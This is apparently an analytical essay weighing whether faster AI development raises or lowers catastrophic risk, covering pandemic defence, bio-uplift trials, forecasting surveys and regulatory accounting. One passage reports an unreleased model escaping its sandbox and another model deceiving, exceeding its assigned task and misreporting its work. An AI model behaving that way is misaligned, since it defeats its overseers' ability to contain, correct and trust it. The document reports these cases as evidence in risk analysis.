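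For much of the world, distributing COVID-19 vaccines was a bigger problem than making them. By the end of 2021, about 58% of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries the share was under 10%. Better allocation can help once supplies arrive. In Sierra Leone, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues helped the government use machine learning to decide which clinics should receive scarce medicines, and estimated that consumption rose by 19%. This kind of allocation does not help a country that is still waiting for its order to be delivered.

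Clean indoor air and protective equipment depend least on AI. They also work before anyone has identified the pathogen. If each infected person infects *R* others, measures that block a share *x* of transmission will end the outbreak when

*R* × (1 − *x*) < 1.

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others (*R* = 3), protective measures must block more than two-thirds of transmission to make an outbreak shrink. Filters, ultraviolet lamps and good masks could provide much of that reduction. AI might help engineers make them cheaper, but paying for them and installing the filters and lamps in millions of buildings would still be slow.

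Airfinity's model gives some idea of what all these stages could achieve together. With strong defences, the ten-year chance of a COVID-scale pandemic falls from 27.5% to 8%, according to Northeast Herald's *Strong pandemic defence system could reduce chance of another COVID like pandemic*, cutting the annual risk by about three-quarters. Much of that reduction would depend on factories and health services, so it can't all be credited to AI.

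### Does AI help people cause outbreaks?

An attacker has to succeed at every one of several stages. If there are four, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance doubles, but if it doubles the chance at all four, the overall chance rises sixteenfold. A model that only helps with the biology, even if it does that very well, may therefore add little danger, but considerably more once it can also help with the other stages.

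Language models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with little background in biology on such tasks. Those who used language models were about four times as accurate as those who didn't. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the models did better still on their own.

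The laboratory evidence that AI helps novices is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person.

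AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People in the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI giving no benefit or more than doubling the chance of success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

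Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected a much larger effect. The median forecaster predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and virologists predicted 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk and nine raised it.

These results offer little reassurance about the models of late 2026. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. It also tested people with almost no laboratory experience, who may be the least dangerous group. In a trial Anthropic reported earlier in 2026, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI on a virology planning task and 0.37 without it. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with experienced people in a real laboratory.

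### What developers say and what their safeguards cost

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model helps someone make chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold as a precaution. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, partly because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

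The biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. With safeguards in place, Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible". This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it is useful mainly because Anthropic publishes the test results, so outsiders such as MCNAIR can examine the reasoning.

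The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier detects a risky biology request, a less capable model answers it instead. In August the company reduced the number of requests diverted this way by about 85%. But it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 was not usable for professional drug development.

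Any estimate of AI's benefits has to account for the diversions. An analyst can't count the vaccines a model would help design if it had no safeguards while also assuming the low misuse risk that safeguards provide. Giving vetted scientists wider access, as Anthropic has begun to do, recovers some of the benefit but adds the task of making sure the vetting works.

### Expert forecasts with and without safeguards

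Williams and colleagues asked their experts how the 0.3% annual risk would change if AI gained various abilities by early 2026. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

They also described a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that world, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most capable models closed and protected them against attempts to get round the safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

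These numbers can be roughly compared with natural outbreaks of similar size. Without the safeguards, AI adds 0.95 percentage points a year. To offset that, it would have to prevent about 14% of the natural outbreaks that kill more than 80,000 people (0.95 ÷ 6.8). With the safeguards, it adds 0.1 points and would have to prevent only about 1.5%. Safeguards therefore affect the balance more than any plausible improvement in vaccine design would. But the comparison is based on the number of outbreaks rather than deaths, and an engineered pathogen might be far deadlier than a natural one.

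There is good reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. AI had already passed the virology test when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet their median forecaster still gave 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that passing a written test was a weaker sign of danger than the experts had supposed. Parry's forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

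### Would the dangerous period start sooner?

AI models can't remove the whole risk by refusing dangerous requests, because AI also speeds up biology in general. People can't yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, partly because nobody knows enough biology. If AI helps scientists make a century of progress in a decade, they could gain that knowledge decades sooner, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. Some opponents of acceleration conclude that AI would increase the biological danger before reducing it.

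The natural reply is that the knowledge will come anyway. Whether that answers the argument depends on how speeding up AI development changes the time between the danger appearing and a defence being ready.

The reply is fairly strong if faster AI brings every discovery forward by five years. The gap between each danger and the defence against it then stays the same length, so the total risk from engineered pathogens doesn't change unless people needed the lost five years to prepare. Protection against natural pandemics also arrives sooner.

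A general speed-up in research is harder to judge. Suppose, for example, that at today's pace the dangerous knowledge is 40 years away and an adequate defence is 60 years away, after which governments need 10 years to build it. People would be exposed for 30 years, from year 40 to year 70. Now suppose AI makes research five times as fast but construction no faster. The knowledge would arrive in year 8 and the defence in year 12, and governments would finish building it in year 22, so people would be exposed for 14 years.

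In this example, faster research cuts the exposure from 30 years to 14. That lowers the total risk if the yearly danger is less than about 2.1 times (30 ÷ 14) what it would have been on the slower path. The yearly danger could easily exceed that, because new techniques would spread while regulators were still learning about the previous ones. Exposure also can't fall below the 10 years of building, however fast the research goes. Even the roughly tenfold compression that Amodei has forecast would shorten it only to 12 years.

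The slower path also gives people 40 years' notice. If governments used that time to halve the yearly danger before it began, the slower path would carry as much risk as 15 years of full exposure, about the same as the faster path. So the date can matter even if the danger is coming anyway. How much it matters depends on how well people would use the extra time, and governments' record on pandemic preparation is poor.

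Some critics go further and argue that AI could end the danger only by controlling everyone who does biology. They add that the exposed period is shortest if AI moves very quickly from helping scientists to running everything, but that this would also leave people the least time to make it safe. This is a serious objection to promises of zero risk, but imperfect protection can still be worthwhile. Clean air or a stock of good masks reduces the harm from an attack without controlling anybody.

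### Could defence gain more than attack?

Defenders have large advantages. They can work openly, use the best models with official approval and spend far more money than a terrorist group can. They can also take many measures, such as screening DNA orders, without knowing the particular pathogen.

Attackers can choose when to strike and look for a place with weak defences, whereas defenders have to protect everyone and test a vaccine before they use it. Developers' safeguards protect against misuse only if all capable models have them. Users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they have downloaded, which is why the package in Williams and colleagues' survey kept the leading models closed.

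To see how much defence has to gain, suppose AI multiplies the number of dangerous releases by *a* and multiplies the share that grow into epidemics by *b*. Human-caused epidemics become rarer only if

*a* × *b* < 1.

If we read the forecast rise from 0.3% to 1.25% as a rise in releases, *a* is about 4.2, and new defences would have to stop about 76% of the releases that would otherwise become epidemics. With the safeguards, *a* falls to 1.33 and the defences would have to stop 25%. The forecasters may already have allowed for some better defences, in which case the real requirement is smaller. Reaching 76% by 2028 looks very hard, given how long it takes to build factories and fit filters, but 25% seems possible in countries that prepare.

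### What would settle the sign

AI very probably reduces the risk from natural pandemics. It doesn't make animals infect people more often, and nobody designs a natural virus to evade vaccines or releases it in several cities at once. The main uncertainty is the size of the benefit. The best evidence would be a measured reduction in the time between the first cases of a real outbreak and when most people at risk have protection. Faster vaccine design alone would prove little. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also expected very advanced AI to lower the risk of natural pandemics and raise that of engineered ones, but this was a judgement, and they measured neither effect.

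We don't yet know whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk of deliberate outbreaks. A repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would help, especially if it included people with some laboratory training and used harmless organisms. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so a result of 25% would be a clear warning. Researchers would also need to know whether screening and classifiers stop skilled people who try to evade them, and whether closed models stay far enough ahead of downloadable ones for the safeguards to matter.

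AI could also raise or lower the risk of laboratory accidents. It may replace some risky experiments with simulations and help staff notice mistakes. But it may also give laboratories many more promising ideas to test. If the number of risky experiments triples while each becomes half as likely to cause an outbreak, accidental outbreaks become 50% more common.

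## Estimating the risk AI adds and whether speed changes it

To judge a speed-up, an analyst needs to know how much it changes the chance of an AI catastrophe:

added risk = risk on the faster timeline − risk on the baseline.

Most published estimates give only the total risk on the timeline the forecaster expects, so they don't show how the speed of development would change it. For example, two people could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One might expect companies to cause it by skipping tests in a hurry, and think a year's delay would cut the chance to 9%. The other might expect a government to use perfectly obedient AI to rule forever, and think a year's delay would make no difference.

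People with opposite views of the total risk can also agree that speed matters little. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If Yampolskiy is right, a delay would postpone the disaster but hardly make it less likely, and if LeCun is right, there is little risk for a delay to reduce. Speed matters most if the risk is somewhere in between, because extra time to prepare might then decide the outcome.

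A delay can't remove more than the total risk, so if the baseline is 0.4%, it can remove at most 0.4 percentage points. A speed-up might add more than that, because someone can consistently think that the present pace is fairly safe and that doubling it would be reckless.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates of the total come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the forecasts of nuclear war above. Forecasting ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in various dangers made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

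In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war.

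*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of paid argument barely changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

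Who took part may have skewed both groups' numbers. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who already took such dangers seriously.

The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee commenting on the announcement said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected specialists and superforecasters to be less easily swayed. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could move an estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

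### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The clearest case in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%.

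The specialists' better predictions of AI progress, such as when AI would win a mathematics medal, don't show that they are also right about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk.

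Forecasters who expect powerful AI later than it arrives will tend to underestimate how much a one-year speed-up matters. Getting it a year sooner takes away 5% of the time left to prepare if it is 20 years away, but 25% if it is four years away.

More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median answer was about 3 hours and 24 minutes. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the evaluation group METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

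### What newer surveys count as a catastrophe

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked directly about catastrophe, using the tournament's definition. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which helps explain why its results appear far more alarming. A million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The paper surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, fraud and weapons. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more. The 18 risks also overlap, since their probabilities add up to at least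 180%.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | The same | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | The same | 10% |
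| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% |
| MIT | Experts on AI risk | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

Some famous people give estimates similar to those of the more worried experts. Axios lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

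### What the slow and rapid forecasts imply about speed

The 2026 panel comes closest to answering whether speed changes the risk, because its experts estimated the risk to be five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

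But the experts were comparing two levels of AI ability in 2030, so the gap between 2% and 10% isn't the effect of speed. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. The slow world might not get very capable AI before 2100. Suppose such AI carries a 10% risk whenever it arrives, and the slow world has a 20% chance of getting it by 2100. The slow world's risk by 2100 is then 2% (0.2 × 10%), which matches the experts' estimate even though the AI is equally dangerous at either speed.

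That explanation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In the earlier survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The term roughly means AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If the slow world also has an 80% chance of getting dangerous AI, a constant 10% risk on arrival would produce an 8% chance of catastrophe. For the chance of catastrophe to be 2%, the risk on arrival would have to be only 2.5%.

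The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. So a 20-year delay, from 2030 to 2050, would lower the risk on arrival by 7.5 percentage points, or about 0.4 points per year of delay.

This figure is probably too high. The 80% and the 2050 came from a question that didn't assume slow progress. If progress were slow, the chance would be lower and the date later, and both would reduce the yearly effect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If progress to 2030 is rapid, that may be because powerful AI was easier to build than people thought, so more companies can build it, and slowing down wouldn't make it harder to build.

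### Why going faster could add risk

The simplest argument that speed adds risk is that safety research takes time. In 2022, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. From this he estimated that the risk falls by one percentage point a year.

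He gave reasons why progress might be less even. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the early years reduce the risk most. Suppose each year of work removes 5% of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. After 20 years the risk is about 18%, and another year lowers it by only 0.9 points. But more people now work on safety than in 2022, and their work may be more useful because they can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

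Events at OpenAI in 2026 provide better evidence that testing needs time. In August, the company paused training of its most advanced systems and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A second reason, given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

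In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before it was due. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it also did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release to customers. A company that rushed development would have less time for such tests.

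In the case of the cancelled release, the newer model was less safe, although McAleese had suggested that more capable models might understand instructions better and therefore be safer. A company rushing to release the model might have found the problem only after millions of people were using it, or not at all.

Still, a model that misreports its work is a long way from one that kills a tenth of humanity. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a release keeps a model away from customers but does much less to reduce the danger that it escapes from the company. The August pause in training addressed that danger more directly.

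More time could also let companies learn how to show that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new generation of AI behaves in ways that are hard to predict. If the leading developers don't yet know how to write a convincing safety case for the next model, having less time to learn probably wouldn't help them.

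Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. Governments can act much faster in an emergency if they already have the power. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though only after Anthropic had released them.

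### Why going faster might not add risk

The main objection is that researchers can't make a dangerous system safe by studying harmless ones. McAleese notes that many alignment experiments need AI models, and researchers who pick the wrong kind of model may waste their work. In 2015, nobody could have studied how a language model misreports its actions, because no language model could carry out a complicated task. If most of the useful research happens in the last few years before superintelligence, losing a year now might do very little harm.

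This is a good argument against counting every year of delay equally, but it supports going faster only if speed gives researchers longer with the useful models. Suppose models become worth studying in year 3 and dangerous in year 7, giving researchers four years to study them. They would still have four years if both dates came a year sooner, but only two if progress doubled in speed, because the dates would move to years 1.5 and 3.5. Researchers would gain time if companies hurried to year 3 and then slowed down. That case for early speed is now much weaker, because models capable of escaping a sandbox already exist.

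A second objection is that computing power may build up during a delay, like the idle chips that worry the AI Futures Project. Whoever resumes development can then make one large jump, with no intermediate models to learn from. If the computing power a given budget buys doubles every year, the same budget will buy eight times as much after a three-year pause. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang. He worries most that cheap hardware would let many small teams build superintelligence, some with no safety staff and most hard for inspectors to find.

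The size of the overhang would depend on the kind of delay. Companies would presumably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and an agreement could limit chips as well as training. The pauses so far have lasted weeks, too short to show what would happen after several years. McAleese himself doubted that rushing was the right answer, because spending heavily on hardware to avoid an overhang would also bring superintelligence closer. He thought slowing hardware progress might be better.

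The third objection is that a careless company may overtake a careful one that slows down. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. MIT makes the same point about any developer that slows down to invest in safety.

An analyst can weigh this against the benefit of extra time. Suppose a year's delay by the careful leader would lower the risk by 1 point whoever gets to superintelligence first, and that the risk is 5 points higher if a careless rival gets there first. If *p* is the extra chance that the rival wins because of the delay, then the delay lowers the risk only if

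1 > 5 × *p*,

that is, if *p* is below 20%. If the leader is two years ahead, *p* may be close to zero. If the leader is two months ahead, it could easily be above 20%.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the leading company is the careful one. Every company has reason to believe this of itself, so the assumption would justify all of them in going faster. It also doesn't support speeding up the whole field, because careless companies would speed up too. OpenAI itself concludes that companies should slow down together. The company wrote that it wants compatible international rules on when development should "slow or stop", and *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". If everyone follows the same rules, a delay gives researchers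 more time without giving anyone else the lead.

### Misuse and concentrated power

McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which come from passing through a change, and state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Losing control of the first superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. Misuse is closer to a state risk, because people can misuse a capable system every year until somebody builds good enough defences. Getting AI sooner starts that period of exposure sooner, and lengthens it if the defences don't also arrive sooner, as with engineered pathogens.

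The 2026 panel's cybercrime forecasts give some indication of how experts think the speed of AI progress affects misuse. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online crime in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about 52% more. Many thought attackers would gain more than defenders, since old computer systems and gullible people are slow to change. These forecasts cover only financial losses, so they don't imply that a catastrophic attack would also become 52% more likely.

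The risk that AI will concentrate power is harder to estimate, and most of the surveys leave it out. A government could use AI to keep itself in power permanently without killing a tenth of humanity, which would fall outside the tournament's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about authoritarian government. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without any assumption about speed, the experts expected little change. A country can recover from authoritarian rule, so these numbers are much too high to use as estimates of permanent tyranny.

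Faster AI development could raise or lower the risk of tyranny. If AI improves very fast, a lead of a few months might give one company or government an overwhelming advantage before rivals, courts or voters could respond. But somebody has to enforce a slowdown, probably by deciding who may own large numbers of chips. McAleese would prefer a few large, visible developers because inspectors can watch them. That would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, so a policy that reduces the risk of losing control of AI may raise the risk of tyranny.

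### Turning the arguments into a range

An analyst can estimate how much speeding up AI development by one year changes the chance of a global catastrophe, including a permanent tyranny. She gives each argument a low, a middle and a high value in percentage points. A negative value means that going faster makes people safer. The values in the table are illustrative, and anyone with better evidence should replace them.

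| Effect of getting AI one year sooner | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for research, testing and laws | 0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Smaller jumps and longer study of useful models | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A change in who gets there first | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Misuse and concentrated power | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Simple total | −1.0 | +0.3 | +1.8 |

In the first row, the high value is McAleese's guess. The middle value keeps his assumption that the risk falls by a fiftieth of its original level each year, but starts from the panel's 10% instead of his 50%. The low value is zero because the extra time would be useless if AI is easy to control or if nobody can control it.

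The low value in the second row assumes that starting earlier, while chips are scarce, extends the crucial period of research by four months. At one point a year, four months is worth about 0.3 points.

The third row depends on which developer speeds up. Suppose a careful developer speeds up and cuts a careless rival's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the rival winning would carry 5 percentage points more risk, the overall risk falls by 0.5 points (0.1 × 5). If the rival speeds up instead, the risk rises by the same amount. The middle value is zero because neither gains an advantage when both speed up equally.

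The fourth row has the weakest support. Its middle value is one fiftieth of an assumed 5% combined risk from misuse and tyranny. The low value allows for the possibility that a slowdown itself leads to tyranny.

The simple total makes the range too wide because it assumes that all four rows reach their lowest or highest values together. If the rows are independent, the analyst can square each row's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. The range then runs from about −0.4 to +1.3 points a year. The rows are not fully independent, since a desperate race would probably make several of them worse at once, so the true upper end may be somewhat higher.

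The middle value of +0.3 is close to the 0.4 implied by the panel's forecasts, which is mildly reassuring. But both calculations use the same 10%, and all of these numbers start from judgement. There is better support for the value being positive than for its size, because almost any general acceleration leaves less time to prepare, while most of the specific reasons for a negative value apply to particular kinds of speed-up, such as a careful leader pulling ahead.

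Specifying the kind of speed-up therefore narrows the range more than another survey would. If all developers speed up together, the third row no longer applies and the range shrinks to about −0.2 to +1.1.

Multiplying these numbers by five won't give the effect of a five-year acceleration. If superintelligence is ten years away, the first year of speed-up removes a tenth of the time left to prepare, and the fifth removes a sixth of what is left by then. So if preparation matters at all, the later years are probably more dangerous.

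## Checking for effects counted twice or left out

Before comparing the deaths faster AI development might prevent with the deaths it might cause, an analyst has to check that she has counted each death exactly once. Regulators have argued about this kind of counting for decades. Two of their disputes are especially useful here: whether the cost of a rule causes deaths, and whether a rule's benefits should include reductions in pollution it wasn't aimed at.

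### Deaths from the cost of regulation

Firms pass on the cost of a new rule through higher prices or lower wages, and people with less money spend less on their health and safety. For instance, Sunstein notes that poorer households have fewer smoke detectors. An expensive rule might therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

In 1990 the decision scientist Ralph Keeney estimated how much a rule had to cost before it led to one extra death. He used data on how American death rates fall as income rises, and assumed that people who lose income take on the death rate of people at the lower income. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) gives his estimate as $7.25 million in 1980 dollars.

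Judge Williams, who also wrote the opinion on fuel economy, took up the idea in *UAW v. OSHA* (1991). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had required employers to lock machines off during repairs. The union seemed to assume that the strictest rule firms could manage would always protect workers better than one that weighed costs. In a separate opinion, Williams answered that this was "not self-evidently true", because each $7.5 million of cost might lead to a death. He admitted that the link between income and health could also arise because healthy people can earn more. The same court rejected the challenges to the rule in 1994, according to OSHA's *General Motors Corporation*.

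A year after Williams's opinion, OMB used the $7.5 million figure to halt a different rule. OSHA wanted to limit workers' exposure to hundreds of airborne substances in industries such as construction and farming. It expected the limits to prevent 8 to 13 deaths and 31,000 illnesses a year, at a cost of up to $163 million. In a letter of 10 March 1992, James MacRae, the acting head of OIRA, divided $163 million by $7.5 million and concluded that the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year. He suspended the review and told OSHA to study the problem.

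The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the letter badly flawed. GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) objects that rich people may live longer for reasons other than their money. Illness makes people poorer, and education improves both health and income. In the data GAO used, men's yearly risk of death fell from about 9 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000 as family income rose from $15,000 to $20,000, and hardly changed at higher incomes. OMB had also ignored the 31,000 illnesses. Keeney, who had called his own figures "very preliminary", told the auditors that OMB had not applied his model properly, although he agreed with the spirit of what OMB had done.

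One of GAO's arguments was weaker. GAO calculated that if construction workers bore their industry's whole cost, each would lose about $29 a year, and it concluded that this was very unlikely to seriously harm anyone's health. But as Broughel and Viscusi point out, a loss that hardly affects any one person can still cause a few deaths among five million people.

The letter also omitted an adjustment for inflation, which is a simpler mistake. Keeney's figure was in 1980 dollars, and prices had risen by roughly two-thirds by the early 1990s. Correcting for this lowers the number of deaths the rule would cause from 22 to about 13, which is at the top of the range that OSHA expected it to prevent.

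### How much a death costs

Most later estimates of the cost that leads to one death are higher than Keeney's, so they imply fewer deaths from a given rule. American studies that compare people's incomes with their death rates put it at $8 million to $26 million in 2015 dollars. Broughel and Viscusi think that even this is too low, because some of the people in these studies are poor as a result of being ill. They prefer a method that Viscusi developed in 1994:

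cost per extra death = value of preventing one death ÷ share of each extra dollar spent on health.

The value of preventing one death is what a large group of people would together pay to avoid one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation put it at $9.4 million in 2015. If people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on health, taking $94 million from them reduces their health spending by $9.4 million, enough to cause one death. Broughel and Viscusi estimated that they spend between 7.6 and 12.5 cents, which implies one death for every $75 million to $123 million lost.

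*The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) later raised the range slightly, to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million of spending per death caused, in 2019 dollars, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. At that midpoint, OSHA's rule would cause about three deaths a year, far fewer than the 8 to 13 it was expected to prevent, so the rule OMB had halted would probably have saved lives overall.

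The newer figure is uncertain too. It depends on the assumption that people's health spending buys about as much safety as they are willing to pay for, and the direct evidence that money lengthens adults' lives is mixed. Among the studies Broughel and Viscusi review, one found that winning the lottery had no effect on adult death rates in Sweden. Another found that deaths in American counties fell by 2% four or more years after a casino opened on tribal land and brought residents money.

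Portney and Stavins (1994), in *Regulatory Review of Environmental Policy*, agreed that regulators should care about a rule's net effect on health, but thought that the health effects of compliance costs would usually be insignificant. They wanted ordinary cost-benefit analysis to remain the main tool. According to Arnold (1995), in *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation*, they also pointed out that the spending a rule causes can do good as well as harm. The later estimates mostly support them, since by those estimates a rule that costs $100 million a year would cause only about one death.

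### Why a cost-benefit sum already includes these deaths

Suppose a rule costs $754 million. By Broughel and Viscusi's lowest estimate from 2017, it causes ten deaths, which an analyst would value at $94 million. The two authors suggest including such deaths in both a rule's net effect on risk and its net benefits.

It makes sense to include the ten deaths when comparing lives lost with lives saved, because that comparison leaves out the money. But adding them to a cost-benefit sum counts the same loss twice. The $754 million is the value of everything people give up to pay for the rule, including about $94 million of health care, and the ten deaths happen because people go without that care. An analyst who subtracts $754 million and then another $94 million counts the same health care twice.

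She should add a further amount only for harm that people ignore when they decide what to give up. For example, someone who skips a vaccination to save money may infect strangers.

### Side benefits of clean-air rules

Disputes over air pollution rules usually concern benefits. A rule that makes power stations emit less mercury may also make them emit fewer fine particles, which kill far more people. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) examined 48 major American air-quality rules issued between 1997 and 2019 for which EPA had put a dollar value on at least some benefits. Co-benefits, which come from reducing pollutants the rule doesn't target, made up 46% of the total value on average, and nearly all of them came from reducing fine particles.

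In half of the 48 rules, the benefits EPA was aiming for did not cover the costs. Aldy and colleagues conclude that co-benefits were pivotal in exactly half of the rules. That is slightly too high, because five rules had costs above their benefits even with co-benefits included. Co-benefits therefore raised total benefits above costs in about 19 rules, or 40%.

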